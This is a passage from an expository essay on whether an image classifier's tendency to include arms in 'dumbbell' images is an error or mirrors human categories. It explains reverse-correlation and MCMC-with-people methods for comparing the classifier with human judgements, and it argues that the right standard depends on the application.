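Knives and phones, like dumbbells, are made to be held, so this is the sort of unit that could put an arm into a preferred image. The evidence for it also came from dataset examples rather than a search, so no regulariser could have added the hands. But it matters whether the object was missing or only unclear. A model that detects a phone in an empty hand has made a mistake, while one that labels a dark blur in someone's hand as a phone is doing what people do, and may well be right. Nandigramwar and colleagues don't report how often each happened. They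 also looked only at the boxes with the strongest responses and didn't switch the unit off to see whether the predictions changed, so the model may rely on the unit less than the examples suggest.

### The same test for people

All of this evidence is about networks. To find out whether people's category includes the arm, researchers would need a comparable picture from people, which psychologists have ways to produce.

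In reverse correlation, people look at hundreds or thousands of pictures of random noise and say whether each one contains a certain thing. The researcher then averages the pictures that got a "yes", averages those that got a "no", and subtracts:

$$C = \bar{n}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{n}_{\text{no}}$$

A pixel is bright in the result *C* if people tended to answer "yes" when it was bright in the noise. If their answers depend on a weighted sum of the pixels, *C* approaches a picture of the weights as the number of trials grows. Showing the same noise to a network would produce a corresponding picture, which could be compared directly with the human one.

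In 2003, the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns told people that half of the noise pictures they would see contained a letter S. None did, but subtracting the average of the pictures people rejected from the average of those they accepted produced a pattern resembling an S, which must have come from what people expected to see. The method is less promising for dumbbells. A letter in noise has no setting, so the experiment could not show whether a companion object would appear too. An arm can also reach a dumbbell from the left, the right or above. Averaging would blur these positions together, so people could strongly expect an arm and still produce a picture without one.

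Sampling from people's choices avoids the blurring. Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths developed this approach in the late 2000s from a standard statistical technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. A participant sees the current picture *x* beside a slightly altered one, *x′*, and picks the better example of the category. The winner becomes the current picture, and the process repeats. Suppose people choose the altered picture with probability

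$$P(x' \text{ wins}) = \frac{p(x')}{p(x) + p(x')}$$

where *p(x)* measures how well picture *x* fits their category. In the long run, each picture then comes up in proportion to *p(x)*, provided that the alterations favour no direction. In experiments with stick-figure animals, people's choices led to recognisably different body shapes for categories such as giraffes and horses. No settings or companions appeared, but none could have, because the program could change only the animals' bodies.

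To test dumbbells, researchers would need a program that can draw the dumbbell, the arm and the bench independently, with or without the others. An image generator trained on photographs wouldn't be suitable, since it might add an arm whenever it improved the dumbbell.

A series of choices would be more informative than a single preferred image. If two pictures of a dumbbell differed only in an arm, and people chose the one with the arm 30% of the time, the arm would be present about 30% of the time over many choices, whereas a search for the single best picture would leave it out. A second series could use the network's class probabilities in place of people's judgements. The invented classifier gave "dumbbell" a probability of 97% with an arm and 83% without, so the arm would be present 0.97/(0.97 + 0.83), or 54%, of the time in its series. Comparing the two percentages would show how much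 more the network favours arms than people do.

The wording of the question would affect people's choices. They may prefer a bare dumbbell when asked which is the better picture of a dumbbell, but will probably choose the one with an arm when asked which better shows what a dumbbell is for. Researchers would have to pick a question before they could say what people's category includes, and might do better to ask both and report the results separately.

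### Choosing the standard

Suppose researchers ran all these tests and got the results in the invented example, where the image is faithful, the arm adds 1.8 to the network's score, and the network favours arms more than people do. Supporters of the failure and category readings could accept all these results and still disagree about whether the network had failed.

A gym that used the network to count unused dumbbells would not want it to favour arms, whatever people associate with the word. A photo library might be happy with the preference, because many customers who search for "dumbbell" want pictures of someone exercising. If the library's photographs resemble the training photographs, 97% and 83% are the right probabilities, so making the network match people's 30% would make its labels less accurate.

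Experiments can estimate how many dumbbells the gym's count would miss, how many empty hands it would count as dumbbells, and how many of the library's searches would return the wrong pictures. The gym and the library would still have to decide which mistakes they could tolerate.
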